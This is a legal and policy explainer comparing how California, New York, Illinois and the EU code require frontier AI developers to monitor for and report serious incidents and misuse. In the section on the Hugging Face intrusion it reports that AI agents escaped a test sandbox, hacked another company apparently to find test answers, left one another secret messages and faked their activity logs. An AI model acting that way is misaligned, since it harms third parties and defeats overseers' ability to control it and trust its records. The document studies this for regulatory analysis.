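# Duties to monitor and duties to report in frontier AI laws

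## What is the difference between a duty to monitor and a duty to report?

A duty to report obliges a company to tell a public authority about an event, such as an accident or a crime. A duty to monitor obliges it to look for such events. A law can impose either one without the other. California and New York require the developers of the most powerful AI models to report serious incidents, but neither state's law expressly requires them to search for such incidents. In the European Union, developers who sign a voluntary code of practice commit to doing both.

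### Frontier models and their misuse

Both state laws concern frontier models, which are foundation models whose training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 computing operations. Foundation models are AI models that learn from a broad range of data and that people can adapt to many different tasks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that California's law covers roughly five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

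These companies develop the models and usually deploy them, which in both laws means making a model available to others. A developer may run the model on its own servers and let the public use it through a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. It may also let other firms build the model into their products. Some developers publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone can run a copy. The way a developer deploys a model largely determines how much of the model's use it can see, since it does not normally receive conversations held on somebody else's computer.

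Misuse occurs when a person uses a model to cause or prepare harm, whereas a malfunction is a fault in the model itself. Sophia (2026), reporting for Reuters, describes a clear case of misuse in which people used a cluster of ChatGPT accounts to run a dating scam aimed at Indonesian men. The operators used the chatbot to write promotional text and advertisements for a fake dating service, then pressed the men who joined to complete tasks that required large payments. OpenAI thought the scheme had probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month. The model was working normally and produced the kind of advertising copy it also writes for honest businesses, which is part of why misuse is hard to spot.

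### How a developer finds out

Much of what a developer knows about misuse comes from its own detection systems. The first stage is usually a classifier, a program that scores conversations for signs of a forbidden activity and flags those above a chosen threshold. Employees then read the flagged conversations. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*, OpenAI's system flags conversations in which someone seems to be planning to hurt others, a human reviewer reads them, and OpenAI can go to the police if the reviewer finds an imminent threat.

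Humans review flagged conversations because the same words can mean very different things. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that people bring up violence in ChatGPT through fiction, history, politics, news and private anger. Only some of these conversations are dangerous. A high threshold for flagging misses real plans, but a low one overwhelms reviewers with harmless text such as crime fiction.

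Developers also learn of misuse from people outside the company. Users, victims and researchers send in tips, and California's law requires every frontier developer to publish a way for people to contact it. Police requests can draw a company's attention to an account. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests. Public material can also start an inquiry. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an investigation into AI-generated social media posts led the company to a much larger operation, built around a self-described expert community with a website full of copied academic work. Even a developer with no classifiers would therefore learn of some misuse, though later and more by chance.

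### One flagged account, from classifier to decision

The best-documented case began in June 2025, when a ChatGPT user in Canada described scenes of gun violence over several days. The conversations set off automated alerts. According to a letter to the Canadian government from O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken the company's usage policies and whether the company should refer the account to law enforcement.

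OpenAI concluded that the account had violated its policies and banned it. Some employees also urged the company to notify the Canadian authorities, but its leaders decided against it, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Israel National News. OpenAI's threshold for a referral at the time was "credible and imminent planning", and the company judged that the conversations did not meet it.

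On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people in and near a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and injured 27. Families, survivors and the province have since sued OpenAI. The South Korean lawyer 정 (2026), in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, notes that several central facts remain unproven, including who made the decision and whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack. The suits allege negligence and product defects and do not rely on the frontier AI laws. Neither state's law would have required a report here, because both cover misuse only at a far greater scale of harm, starting at roughly fifty people killed or seriously injured or a billion dollars of damage.

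The case still helps distinguish the two duties because it contains a failure of each kind. OpenAI's monitoring, which no frontier AI law required, identified the attacker from the banned account eight months before the attack, but the company did not share this information outside the company. A duty to report with a low enough threshold would have covered the decision not to share it. The attacker also had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning banned users missed. The company found that account only after the attacker's name became public. A duty to report what the company knew could not have helped before then, because OpenAI did not know about the account. O'Leary does not describe what the attacker wrote on it, so it may have contained no warning.

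What the authorities hear therefore depends on both the classifier's threshold, which limits what a company's staff see, and the referral threshold, which limits what they pass on. After the attack, OpenAI committed to reviewing both. It had already loosened its referral criteria so that it no longer required a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria the company would report the account it had banned.

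In a Florida case from May 2026, by contrast, OpenAI did report a user to the FBI. ChatGPT's automated safeguards had flagged messages in which he described a detailed plan to kill his former girlfriend, and human reviewers had read them. Investigators compared the logs with texts he had sent her and arrested him, and he later pleaded guilty, according to *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline, as Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, so outsiders cannot tell whether that is a large or a small share of the threats its reviewers saw.

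### Four kinds of duty

Suppose gas is leaking from a pipe in a rented house, and the law requires the landlord to call the gas company. Legislators could write that duty in at least four ways.

The mildest duty is to report what you know. A landlord who has gone down to the cellar, smelled the gas and found the cracked joint has what lawyers call actual knowledge, meaning awareness of the fact itself. A landlord who never goes into the cellar does not have it, although many laws treat deliberately avoiding a suspected fact as knowledge, under a doctrine called wilful blindness.

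A stricter law would require the call as soon as the landlord had information that gave reason to believe gas was leaking. If two tenants had rung to complain of a smell and headaches, even a landlord who had not checked and sincerely blamed the drains would have to make the call, because a reasonable person would suspect gas from those complaints. The duty would still depend only on information that had reached the landlord, so it would not arise if no tenant rang.

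Legislators could go further and treat the landlord as knowing whatever a reasonable inquiry would have shown. If nobody has complained about a twenty-year-old boiler, but the yearly check that careful landlords make would have found its leak, the landlord would count as having known about it. This is called constructive knowledge, and statutes often signal it with the phrase "knew or should have known". Failing to check can now lead to liability, but only if there was a leak and a reasonable check would have found it.

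The strictest version is a duty to run a system for finding problems. Under such a law, a landlord must, for example, fit gas detectors, have an engineer inspect every year and keep the records. A landlord who skips the inspection breaks this law even if every pipe is sound, while one who inspects properly but misses a hidden crack has probably complied. Unless the law also requires landlords to report what the inspection finds, a landlord could record a leak in the logbook and never tell the gas company.

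For an AI developer the same four duties would look like this:

| Duty | When the developer must act | What a regulator must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Report what you know | Staff have established that the model helped a user carry out an attack | The developer was aware of the incident |
| Report what your facts give you reason to believe | Staff have read a flagged conversation that closely matches an attack in the news | The developer had these facts, and they pointed to an incident |
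| Report what reasonable inquiry would have shown | Nobody at the company has noticed, but an ordinary review of its records would have revealed the link | An incident occurred, and a reasonable developer would have found it |
| Run a system that searches | From the model's release, whether or not anything has gone wrong | The system was missing or inadequate |

The top two rows are knowledge-triggered reporting duties, which begin only when the developer knows of an incident or has facts that suggest one. The bottom row is an active monitoring duty. Constructive knowledge falls between them because it is formally a reporting rule but pressures the developer to look for incidents.

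Some cases do not fit neatly into one row. An automated alert that no employee has opened is hard to classify because neither state law defines what it takes for a company to "discover" an incident or "learn" a fact. The second Tumbler Ridge account would be difficult for a different reason. Under a monitoring duty, a regulator would have to show that OpenAI's system for catching returning users was worse than the law required, not just that it missed the account.

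### The three texts

On its plainest reading, California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, imposes a duty to report what a developer knows, because the time for reporting runs from "discovering" an incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on 29 September 2025, and it has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers all frontier developers and places extra duties on large ones, those with revenue above 500 million dollars in the preceding calendar year.

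New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the final amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue and covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate in New York. Its reporting rule, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), also applies once a developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the act belongs in the second row of the table.

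The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code, not a law. Independent experts wrote it, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. The Act's underlying rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in that group above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, but the chapter's lead drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's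 *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signatories undertake to gather information about a model after its release, which the EU calls post-market monitoring, and to report serious incidents. The chapter's practical reason for monitoring before an incident is that, by the time a company hears of one, information about what led up to it may be scattered or gone.

The American laws punish a company for hiding an incident but not for failing to find it, a gap that the European code tries to close. Suppose two developers' models each give a user expert help with a chemical weapon, and both users go on to attack a crowd. One developer employs reviewers, finds the conversations within the week and must report to the state or face a penalty. The other doesn't monitor how its model is used. Its user's attack is widely covered in the news, but nothing in the coverage connects it to a chatbot, and the developer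 has nothing it must report until a detective or a journalist makes that connection.

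## What must be reported in California and New York, and what starts the clock?

California and New York require frontier developers to report the same four kinds of event, defined in both laws as critical safety incidents. The laws differ mainly in how quickly a developer must report and what it must learn before the deadline starts.

### The triggers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a frontier developer to report any critical safety incident involving its frontier models to the state's Office of Emergency Services "within 15 days of discovering the critical safety incident" (Business and Professions Code, section 22757.13(c)). The report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model.

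The act does not define "discovering", so a company with strong but incomplete evidence could argue that it was still investigating and had not yet discovered anything. It is an open question whether a court would extend the word to facts that a company should have found or deliberately avoided finding.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and either of two events can start the clock. In the New York State Senate's text of section 1422, the 72 hours run from "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred", or from when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The developer controls when it makes a determination, and could keep an investigation open for weeks without formally concluding anything. The reasonable-belief wording takes away much of that freedom, because the clock can start once the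 developer has enough evidence, even if it hasn't reached a conclusion.

The word "or" between the two starting points leaves some room for dispute. A developer that had strong evidence on Monday and reached its conclusion the following Monday might argue that it can choose either date, and pick the later one. On that reading, the reasonable-belief wording would bind only developers that never reached a conclusion, and a slow investigation would delay the deadline. A court would more likely apply whichever date came first.

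New York's regulator may be able to settle such questions before a court has to. The RAISE Act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to receive the reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has broad power to make rules under the act. California gave its Office of Emergency Services no comparable power, so a court or the legislature will probably have to settle what "discovering" means there.

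Both states also require a developer that discovers an incident posing "an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury" to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York uses the word "discovers" here too, so its reasonable-belief wording does not apply to this deadline.

Illinois passed a similar law in the summer of 2026, but kept only the stricter of New York's two starting points. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, developers must report to both a state agency and the attorney general within 72 hours of learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger. The date the reporting duty takes effect is less clear. The news site MeriTalk SLG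 cites a press release from the governor that gives 1 January 2027 as the act's effective date, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) dates the core requirements from 1 January 2028. Both can be right if the act takes effect a year before its main duties do.

### The four kinds of incident

The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) copies California's definitions almost word for word, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists the same four entries.

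| Kind of incident | What must have happened | Harm needed |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised weights | Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them | A death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm on the scale that defines a catastrophic risk |
| Loss of control | People lose control of a frontier model | A death or bodily injury |
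| Deception of the developer | A model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour | None, but the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

Misuse by a model's users generally has to be reported only if the resulting harm meets all the requirements in the definition of catastrophic risk. The exception is when someone steals the model's weights and then uses them to hurt someone.

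The risk must be foreseeable and material. The way the developer builds, stores, uses or deploys the model must contribute materially to one of two outcomes: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage and losses above one billion dollars. All of that harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
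- act without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Both laws make several exceptions. Information does not count if people could already get it, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. Lawful activity by the federal government does not count either. Harm involving a model combined with other software does not count if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

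The statutes leave unclear whether a catastrophic risk has materialised when an attack partly fails. Suppose a man gets expert help from a model and releases a nerve agent in a full concert hall, but his equipment jams and only twelve people go to hospital. A risk normally materialises when the feared event happens, which here means more than 50 casualties. But one could also argue that the catastrophic risk materialised in part and that the twelve injuries were harm "resulting from" it. The first reading fits the words better, but neither statute rules out the second.

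### Why most misuse is not reportable

The list of things the model must do excludes more misuse than the casualty figure does, although summaries of these laws mostly focus on the figure. The Tumbler Ridge attack, with 35 people killed or injured, fell short of the figure, but it would not have qualified with a higher toll either. If someone planned a shooting with a chatbot's help and hit 60 people, the attack would pass the casualty threshold, but the model would have done none of the three things on the list, because a gun is not a chemical or nuclear weapon and a human fired it.

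The same problem arises with computer crime, where the law is more likely to apply the more of the work the criminal leaves to the model. If a hacker directs a model step by step, reading its output and telling it what to try next, that human oversight takes the attack outside the definition. If the hacker instead gives an AI agent a target and leaves it to work unsupervised, the attack may count, provided it does more than a billion dollars of damage.

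The ChatGPT dating scam was a large fraud, but it shows how far ordinary misuse falls short of the definition. If it caught 500 victims a month and each lost $2,000, it would take in $1 million a month and need more than eighty years to reach $1 billion. Even then, the money would have come from thousands of separate frauds rather than a single incident, and humans ran the operation throughout. OpenAI would have owed neither state a report even if it had discovered every detail on the first day. The Russian influence campaign that OpenAI disclosed in 2026 is even further from the definition, since propaganda of that kind destroys no property and causes no physical injury by itself.

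This leaves a small group of extreme cases, mostly weapons of mass destruction and highly autonomous attacks. Even for these, the duty to report misuse arises only after the harm. Suppose a reviewer reads a conversation in which a user gets working instructions for a nerve agent and names the station where he will release it. Nobody has been hurt yet, so no catastrophic risk has materialised and there is no critical safety incident. The 24-hour rule doesn't apply either, because it requires an existing incident that poses an imminent danger. The company would very probably call the police anyway, as OpenAI did in the Florida case, but neither statute would require it to.

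### How the wording changed

Earlier drafts in both states covered much more. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the first, California's SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bill would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after learning of it or forming a reasonable belief that it had occurred, according to a summary on the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech. New York and Illinois now use much the same trigger, but California does not.

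When Wiener returned with SB 53, the bill had the present 15-day deadline and the word "discovering", but applied them to more events. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025, describes that version. A developer would have had to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt. Loss of control would have counted if it damaged property. The bill also covered models that deceived their developers, whether or not the deception demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe.

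The July bill also covered models that "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", which would have included a human hacker's use of a model as an assistant. It added up losses from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", so a long-running fraud or extortion campaign could in principle have reached the billion-dollar threshold. The final act counts only losses from a single incident and covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight.

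By 11 September the bill had lost most of this. A second analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that lawmakers had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, partly by counting some kinds of incident only if they caused harm. Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They broadened the bill in one respect, by lowering the casualty threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50. That makes little difference to misuse, since very few crimes involving a chatbot would hurt between 51 and 100 people and also meet the other conditions.

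New York began with an even broader idea of an incident. As its sponsors introduced it in March 2025, the RAISE Act covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", and so would have required reports of near misses. The version that the legislature passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), added known cases of actual critical harm. It then listed four kinds of warning sign:

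- a model acting on its own and not at a user's request;
- the theft, malicious use or escape of a model's weights;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of a model.

The last of these would have covered a good deal of misuse. If a user had obtained working instructions for a nerve agent in breach of the developer's terms and been arrested before using them, the developer would arguably have had to report the incident within 72 hours. The law in force from January 2027 will not require that report.

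Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill too vague. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says she reportedly threatened to replace the entire text with California's law or veto the bill, then negotiated a compromise with its sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores. Her memorandum on signing the bill in December 2025, quoted in Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025), described a deadline of 72 hours after a company had "made or reached the determination" that an incident had occurred. On its own, that wording would have let companies control their own deadlines, but the final amendments put it alongside the reasonable-belief wording from the legislature's bill. New York kept its stricter clock but accepted California's much shorter list of things to report.

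### The Hugging Face intrusion

The first prominent incident to test these definitions came in July 2026 and involved a malfunction rather than misuse. OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that several models escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test.

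About 700 AI agents joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The security company Recorded Future reports that the recovered activity amounted to roughly 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, and that the intruders gained administrative access to internal systems and read some source code. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models, datasets or services.

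At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. His conclusion is easy to follow for three of the four kinds of incident. There are no reports that anybody stole a frontier model's weights and hurt someone as a result. OpenAI lost control of its models, but nobody was killed or injured. The conduct also fits the definition of catastrophic risk in two ways, because the models carried out a cyberattack without human supervision and had evaded their developer's control, but no public account puts the damage anywhere near a billion dollars.

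Deception is the hardest category to judge. An independent report from the research organisation METR, summarised by Mission Local, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Falsified logs look very much like a deceptive technique against a developer's monitoring, which is the only kind of incident that doesn't require an injury. The statute excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself, though KQED reads it as also excluding the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running. That test measured whether a model could find and exploit security flaws on its own, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). It was not designed to find out whether agents would falsify their logs.

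A regulator could therefore have argued that the exclusion did not apply. It would still have had to show that the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase the act does not define. Agents that break into another company and tamper with the records of what they did could plausibly meet that standard. The state disagreed. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that the legislature had not intended SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

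The broader drafts would probably have covered the hack. The July 2025 version of SB 53 counted a loss of control that damaged property, and the repair costs at Hugging Face might have qualified. New York's original bill listed both autonomous behaviour and the critical failure of controls. Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have applied as well. OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, has since called for SB 53 to be strengthened. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in November 2026 over the lack of safeguards he blames for the hack, rather than over a failure to report it, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026).

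### Knowing of the harm and knowing of the model's part

The intrusion also shows how harm can become known before its cause does. Hugging Face detected the intruders and shut them out on its own, then disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI published its account on 21 July, according to the AI Incident Database. KQED reports that Hugging Face had stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. For part of that week, the break-in was public but OpenAI did not yet know that its models had carried it out.

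A critical safety incident consists of a harm and a model's contribution to it, so a developer that knows only about the harm has not discovered an incident and lacks the facts to reasonably believe that one occurred. If the Hugging Face attack had been serious enough to report, California's 15 days would have started when OpenAI connected the attack to a model, not when the news broke. OpenAI made that connection no later than 21 July, so the report would have been due by 5 August at the latest.

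OpenAI may have had reason to make the connection sooner. According to Mission Local, the company acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity as early as May. The intrusion had not yet happened, so those signs could not count as discovering it, but they bear on how quickly OpenAI should have suspected its own agents once Hugging Face described an automated attack. Outside investigators did not resolve this question because they had agreed not to examine how effectively OpenAI investigated the incident or fixed its causes. New York's wording would at least have let a regulator ask when the available facts pointed to OpenAI's models, whereas California's would have required the regulator to prove when the company actually found out.

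Misuse makes this gap wider. If a gas attack injures 60 people in a railway station, the whole country knows within the hour. But the evidence that the attacker spent the previous month asking a chatbot about the gas is in the developer's records and perhaps on the attacker's phone, not in any public source. To know that it has something to report, the developer must learn four things that the news doesn't supply: that the attacker used its model, that the model's help was at expert level, that he could not readily have found the same information elsewhere, and that the help materially contributed to the attack.

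Sometimes the police will find the conversations first, on a seized phone. Detectives may ask the developer for the full account history, and the company may first learn of its model's role from that request. It would then have to report to one part of government what it had just learned from another. If anyone can download the model's weights, hearing from the police may be the only way the developer ever finds out.

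### One attack, two deadlines

The following invented example applies both laws to a single attack. The developer runs the model on its own servers and keeps its users' conversations.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 March, 9 a.m. | A classifier flags a conversation about a toxic gas, and nobody opens the alert | No clock | No clock |
| Saturday 6 March | A man releases the gas in a railway station and seriously injures 60 people | No clock | No clock |
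| Tuesday 9 March, 10 a.m. | The police name a suspect, and a reviewer finds his account and reads detailed instructions for making the same gas | Clock arguably starts; report due by 24 March | Clock starts; report due by 10 a.m. on Friday 12 March |
| Monday 15 March, 4 p.m. | The company's chemists confirm that the help was at expert level and not publicly available, and the company concludes that an incident occurred | Clock starts at the latest; report due by 30 March | The deadline has passed |

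On 1 March there is no incident, even if a reviewer read the conversation that morning, because nobody has been harmed. On 6 March the incident has happened, but the company knows only part of what happened. Staff who see the news that evening have no more reason than anyone else to connect it to their own model.

New York's 72 hours start on 9 March, when the reviewer has the name, the gas and the instructions. Together these would lead most people to believe that the model helped. The company could object that its reviewer is not a chemist and could not tell expert help from a school textbook. That objection might delay the deadline by a few hours, but probably not by a week, because the law requires a reasonable belief, not proof. In California, the company has a stronger argument that it discovered the incident only when its chemists had finished. The later of California's two possible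 deadlines is 18 days after New York's.

If the conversation also revealed a second canister meant for another station, both laws would set a much earlier deadline. The company would have to alert the police or another suitable authority by 10 a.m. on Wednesday 10 March. This deadline would apply because the attack is already an incident and the second canister makes the danger imminent.

If instead the reviewer never searches for the suspect's name, none of the events listed after 6 March happen. The alert from 1 March stays unopened, and the company has no report to make until a detective contacts it. A regulator might argue that the alert was a fact the company had learned, because its own software produced it, but neither act specifies whose knowledge counts as the company's.

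### Who faces a penalty

Every frontier developer must report, but only large ones can face a civil penalty for failing to. In California, each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. In New York, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, 2026). The New York legislature's original bill would have allowed $10 million and then $30 million. The attorney general brings the case in both states, and New York's act gives victims no right to sue under it.

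A company with revenue of 500 million dollars or less in the preceding calendar year therefore breaks the law if it conceals an incident, but neither act sets a civil penalty for that. This could matter for a well-funded start-up, which may raise enough from investors to train a frontier model long before it sells much. The penalties are small for the companies that can face them. A million dollars is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for even the smallest of these companies, and at most 0.01 per cent for a developer with revenue in the tens of billions. Bad publicity and the risk of other lawsuits probably matter more when a company decides whether to report.

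The state may also struggle to notice that a report is missing. California protects employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general about a violation, and members of the public can file their own reports. Developers' reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot check who has filed one. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, concludes that California still needs to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised annual summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, and New York's new office must start doing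 the same a year later. Because the definition is so narrow, the first summaries may contain very little, and readers will not be able to tell whether few incidents occurred or incidents went undetected.

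## Do the state laws require developers to look for misuse in any indirect way?

Both state laws create an indirect duty to look for misuse, but the developer largely decides how demanding that duty is. Each law requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how the company manages catastrophic risk. A company that promises in its framework to monitor its users breaks the law if it stops. The duty is slight if the company promises very little.

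### How a promise to monitor becomes enforceable

Section 22757.12(a) of California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, the eighth of which is "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". Under section 22757.15, the attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a large frontier developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

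Suppose a developer writes in its framework that an employee will read every conversation its chemical-weapons classifier flags within two days. The act does not mention classifiers or review deadlines, so the company could have left that sentence out. Later, the classifier flags 1,000 conversations a day, and the company cuts its review team so far that it can read only 400 a day. After thirty days, 18,000 conversations are unread, most of them past the deadline.

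The company has broken the law, even if all of those conversations were harmless. The attorney general would have to prove what the company promised and that it fell behind, but not that an incident occurred or that anyone at the company knew of misuse. In effect, its own promise has given the company a duty to actively monitor. The act sets the penalty per violation but does not specify whether thousands of late reviews count as one violation or as thousands.

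If the company had promised in its framework only that it "uses a range of tools to monitor for misuse, as appropriate", the same backlog would probably not break that promise, because the company would still be using some tools and could decide for itself what is appropriate. The attorney general would have a good case only if monitoring had nearly stopped.

The statute requires large developers to describe their approach to identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, and then to act as they described. Some summaries overstate this requirement. For example, MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, writes that the law requires large developers to "identify and respond to" these incidents.

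The clause seems to require some process for learning of incidents, but not one that involves examining what users do. A developer might write that it does not look for incidents and relies on the police, journalists and users to tell it about them. Read literally, that is a truthful description of an approach, and the developer would comply with it by waiting. The attorney general could reply that the act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and that waiting is not a protocol. Courts must also interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes. These arguments would probably succeed against a framework with no process at all, but might not against one that provided an email address and an employee to read the messages.

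It is also narrow, because misuse generally becomes a critical safety incident only after extreme harm. A company could cover the subject by promising to search its records after a major attack, without promising to look for people who are planning one. A promise to look for such people is more likely to appear under the third subject on the list, measures to reduce catastrophic risk, because monitoring users is a common measure.

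A company can also make promises on subjects the law doesn't require it to cover. OpenAI's framework, for instance, covers the use of models for influence operations, which fall outside California's definition of catastrophic risk. The penalty clause refers to the framework as a whole, so OpenAI might also be penalized for breaking a promise about influence operations, although it could argue that the legislature meant to penalize only broken promises on the required subjects.

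Developers can change their promises, but a company that makes a material change must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, sees an advantage in this, because companies can't abandon their commitments "quietly" when competition intensifies. But the developer with the backlog could still openly replace "within two days" with "promptly" and explain that it needed more flexibility. It would remain liable for delays before the change, but not for later ones. Since the 30 days run from the change, the published framework may also contain a promise for up to a month after the company has dropped it.

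### New York's version of the clause

New York copied California's ten subjects but changed the wording of the duty. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the amended wording of the RAISE Act, requires a large frontier developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, whereas California asks only how the company "approaches" them.

The words "in detail" could matter a good deal, because both states punish a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document". In New York, a regulator could argue that a framework with one general sentence about finding incidents is not compliant, even if the company does everything it promises in that sentence. That argument is harder to make in California, because a brief description of an approach is still a description. New York's word "handles" also suggests an account of what the company does, while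 California's "approaches" might cover a statement of principles.

New York's regulator can also add to the requirements. Section 1429 lets the office that receives incident reports consider additional reporting or publication rules that would help safety and transparency. The office could plausibly require companies to publish what share of use they monitor, but it is doubtful that it could order them to monitor more, because this part of its power concerns disclosure.

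Lawyers already treat a detection process as a practical necessity. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* advises companies to "implement processes to identify events that may constitute critical safety incidents". That is sensible advice for a company that has to report within 72 hours, but the act lets the company decide how good those processes need to be.

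### What the companies promise

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published fuller frameworks, but that these are weak and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

The companies' frameworks differ a lot in their wording on finding incidents after release. The table compares OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (28 May 2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and the governance and incident-response parts of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. It separates firm statements, which a company would break by stopping the activity, from looser descriptions and aims.

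| Developer | Firm statements | Descriptions and aims | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "We have measures in place to monitor for and report on" potential safety incidents | Incidents may come to light through automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators, the press, or reviews of activity on and off the platform | A separate response plan governs how staff judge severity and whom they notify |
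| Google DeepMind | No external release of a model at a tracked danger level until a governance body accepts the remaining risk | "We strive to learn from our post-market monitoring mechanisms"; safeguards "may include" monitoring | Material changes to the safety case go back to the governance body |
| Meta | "We maintain a comprehensive global incident response program" | The programme includes identifying incidents "from both internal and external sources" | Meta reports critical incidents "as appropriate" |

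OpenAI's framework is the most specific of the three about how the company might learn of an incident. It also lists classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations among the tools OpenAI uses after a launch. California could fairly accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework if the company dismantled all of this, but the case would be much weaker if it only halved its review team or stopped monitoring one product, because the framework doesn't specify staffing levels or the share of conversations covered.

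OpenAI's AI Safety Incident Response Plan may contain the details that would settle such a dispute. The framework commits the company to following that plan when it handles incidents but does not reproduce the plan's procedures. Breaching the plan could therefore also breach the framework, though an outsider would have no way to notice.

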